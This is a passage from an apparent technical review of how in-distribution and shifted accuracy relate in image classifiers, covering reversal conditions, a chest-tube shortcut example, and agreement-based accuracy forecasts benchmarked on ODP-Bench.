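| 2019 | Difficulty account | Forbids scatter and inverse trends, both of which turned up later |
| 2019 | ColoredMNIST | Its makers built the reversal into the data |
| December 2020 | Error-similarity account | States conditions for a line but does not say which kinds of shift break them |
| July 2021 | Camelyon17, noise and wildlife exceptions, with the Gaussian account | Explains noise after the fact, then correctly forecasts the effect of matched noise |
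| 2022 | Inverse trends on Camelyon17 | Teney and colleagues report the trends and their explanation together |
| 2024 | Reversal condition for benchmarks | Comes after ColoredMNIST but before the audit |
| June 2024 | Inverse trends from label noise | Theorem and experiments appear in the same paper |
| March 2025 | Audit of standard benchmarks | Applies a more general form of the reversal condition |
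| October 2025 | Inverse subsets within rising benchmarks | The search finds opposed examples but no theory had said which they would be |

The reversal condition comes from Salaudeen et al., who argued that benchmarks lack a strong positive trend when they reverse non-causal correlations. ColoredMNIST satisfies the condition, but it is weak confirmation because researchers had known for years that ordinary training fails on it. The boldest advance predictions came from the difficulty account, and they were wrong. The error-similarity account has not been refuted, mainly because it sets no limit on how far two distributions may differ.

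### What a rising trend is evidence for

According to Salaudeen and colleagues, the rising trends are commonly taken to mean that spurious correlations that help in distribution and harm under shift are rare in practice. They instead take the trends to mean that the standard benchmarks, as usually scored, fail to reveal such correlations. The disagreement also matters for causal modelling. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) note in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* that benchmark results have cast doubt on the promise that it leads to robust models. But if the benchmarks contain no harmful spurious features, we would expect ordinary training to do well on them, and its success is little evidence for or against methods designed to avoid such features.

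A medical example from Stanford HAI shows how a benchmark can fail to reveal that a model relies on a shortcut. A model trained to detect collapsed lungs learned to look for chest tubes, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. If tubes are equally common among collapsed-lung patients at another hospital, they remain just as useful there, and models that exploit them will do better at both hospitals. But patients who haven't been diagnosed yet have no tubes, so a model that relies on tubes alone will find none of their collapsed lungs. Both shifts are realistic, but only the second lowers the accuracy of models that use the shortcut.

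Some evidence also suggests that the type of shift affects which methods succeed. *OoD Bench* (2022) distinguishes two kinds of shift across common datasets and finds that algorithms with strengths on one have limitations on the other. A benchmark suite dominated by one kind could therefore make a method that helps with the other look useless.

A positive correlation between in-distribution and shifted accuracy does not by itself show that harmful correlations are rare in practice or that a particular benchmark lacks them. Models that all rely on a harmful feature to the same degree can still form a rising line. To show that harmful correlations are rare, researchers would need a representative sample of the shifts that deployed models encounter, and benchmark collections do not provide one. To show that a benchmark lacks them, researchers would need to directly compare a predictor that uses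 only core features with an ordinary one.

For the same reason, the audit's advice to prefer benchmarks without a positive trend is too simple. It would favour test sets whose trends are weak for other reasons, such as the standard Camelyon17 test hospital, where the scatter may come from the stain, or any test set with enough random label errors. It would also exclude benchmarks that penalise reliance on a spurious feature if the models tested relied on it to a similar degree. A benchmark with a positive trend is still the right one for a deployment that involves the same shift.

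### Looking for a breakdown without labels

All these tests use labels for the shifted data. The main alternative, which doesn't need those labels, is to measure how often pairs of models agree. Baek and colleagues plot how often two networks agree before the shift against how often they agree after it. If the points lie near a line, its slope and intercept can be used as estimates for the accuracy line, and each network's accuracy after the shift can then be predicted from its in-distribution accuracy. Where agreement followed a line, the average error of their predictions was at most two percentage points.

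A weak linear fit for agreement was a warning sign in both of the exceptions tested. On Camelyon17, R² was low for both agreement and accuracy, and on iWildCam it was 0.42 for agreement and 0.74 for accuracy. But a strong fit for agreement doesn't guarantee that its slope matches the slope for accuracy. On CIFAR-10.2, both fits had an R² above 0.99, but the slope was 0.77 for accuracy and 0.84 for agreement, a statistically significant difference. For a network with 90% in-distribution accuracy, the agreement line predicts 80.2% accuracy under shift, while the accuracy line predicts 75.7%.

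Under the Gaussian conditions, agreement and accuracy can have different slopes. For example, if linear classifiers make independent errors and the accuracy line has a slope of 0.67 under the shift, two classifiers with 90% accuracy agree on 82% of examples before the shift and 68% after it. Two with 80% accuracy agree on 68% before and 59% after. On the probit scale, the agreement line through these two points has a slope of 0.56. This difference is consistent with Baek and colleagues' finding that the lines matched only for neural networks.

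If the difference between the classes disappears (α = 0), every classifier has 50% accuracy, but two classifiers whose scores have a correlation of 0.9 still agree on 86% of the examples. Reversing the direction of the difference does not change how often they agree.

That last result holds beyond Gaussian data. Swapping every label in a shifted two-class dataset leaves the inputs unchanged, so every prediction, confidence value and rate of agreement stays the same, but an accuracy of 80% becomes 20% and a rising trend becomes a falling one. No method that uses only unlabelled inputs can distinguish the two cases without an assumption about the labels. ColoredMNIST is close to this extreme. Two classifiers that use only colour agree on every image before and after the shift, but their accuracy drops from 85% to 10%.

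*ODP-Bench* is the widest test of label-free accuracy forecasts, covering ten methods, 29 shifted datasets and 1,444 trained models. It scores each method by the rank correlation between its forecasts and the models' actual accuracies, and counts the method as effective if the correlation is above 0.7. For Waterbirds and CheXpert (chest X-rays), the shifted set is the worst-performing subgroup.

| Dataset | What changes | Agreement method | Effective methods |
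|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial corruption | 0.99 | 9 of 10 |
| NICO++ | Background | 0.93 | 9 of 10 |
| Satellite photographs | Year and region | 0.86 | 4 of 10 |
| iWildCam | Camera | 0.51 | 0 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | Background | 0.47 | 1 of 10 |
| Terra Incognita | Camera | 0.42 | 0 of 10 |
| CheXpert | Patient group | −0.53 | 1 of 10 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | −0.64 | 2 of 10 |

The benchmark's overall conclusion is that current methods handle artificial corruptions but generally fail on natural shifts. That is too harsh for the agreement method, which has a correlation above 0.7 on 20 of the 29 datasets, more than any other method. Six of the ten methods reach that level on seven datasets or fewer. One of those six, which uses an energy score, has negative correlations on 23 datasets, possibly because its score runs in the opposite direction, and these lower the published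 averages.

NICO++ and Waterbirds both change the background, but only in Waterbirds is the background strongly correlated with the label in training. *ODP-Bench* suggests that models become overconfident when the label is correlated with an irrelevant feature in this way. In CelebA, for example, they classify blond men as not blond with high confidence because they have learned to associate blond hair with women. Confidence and agreement between models therefore remain high on the images where accuracy has fallen sharply.

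On Camelyon17 and CheXpert, the models that the agreement method ranked higher tended to be less accurate. A user could have anticipated this problem on Camelyon17 from the low R² for agreement. The result for Terra Incognita is harder to reconcile with the correlation of 0.89 in the earlier table. For this dataset, *ODP-Bench* used only two architectures, with three kinds of pretraining, and averaged over several held-out cameras, so its models probably covered a narrower range of accuracy.

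A poor fit for agreement is therefore a reason to distrust in-distribution accuracy, but a good fit can't rule out a reversal. A few labels from the shifted data can help considerably. Comparing two models on a two-class task requires labels only for examples on which they disagree, since the others affect both accuracies equally. Suppose they disagree on 20% of the shifted data, and model A is right on 65 of 100 randomly chosen disagreements. A then leads by an estimated 20% × (0.65 − 0.35) = 6 points, with a standard error of about 2 points.
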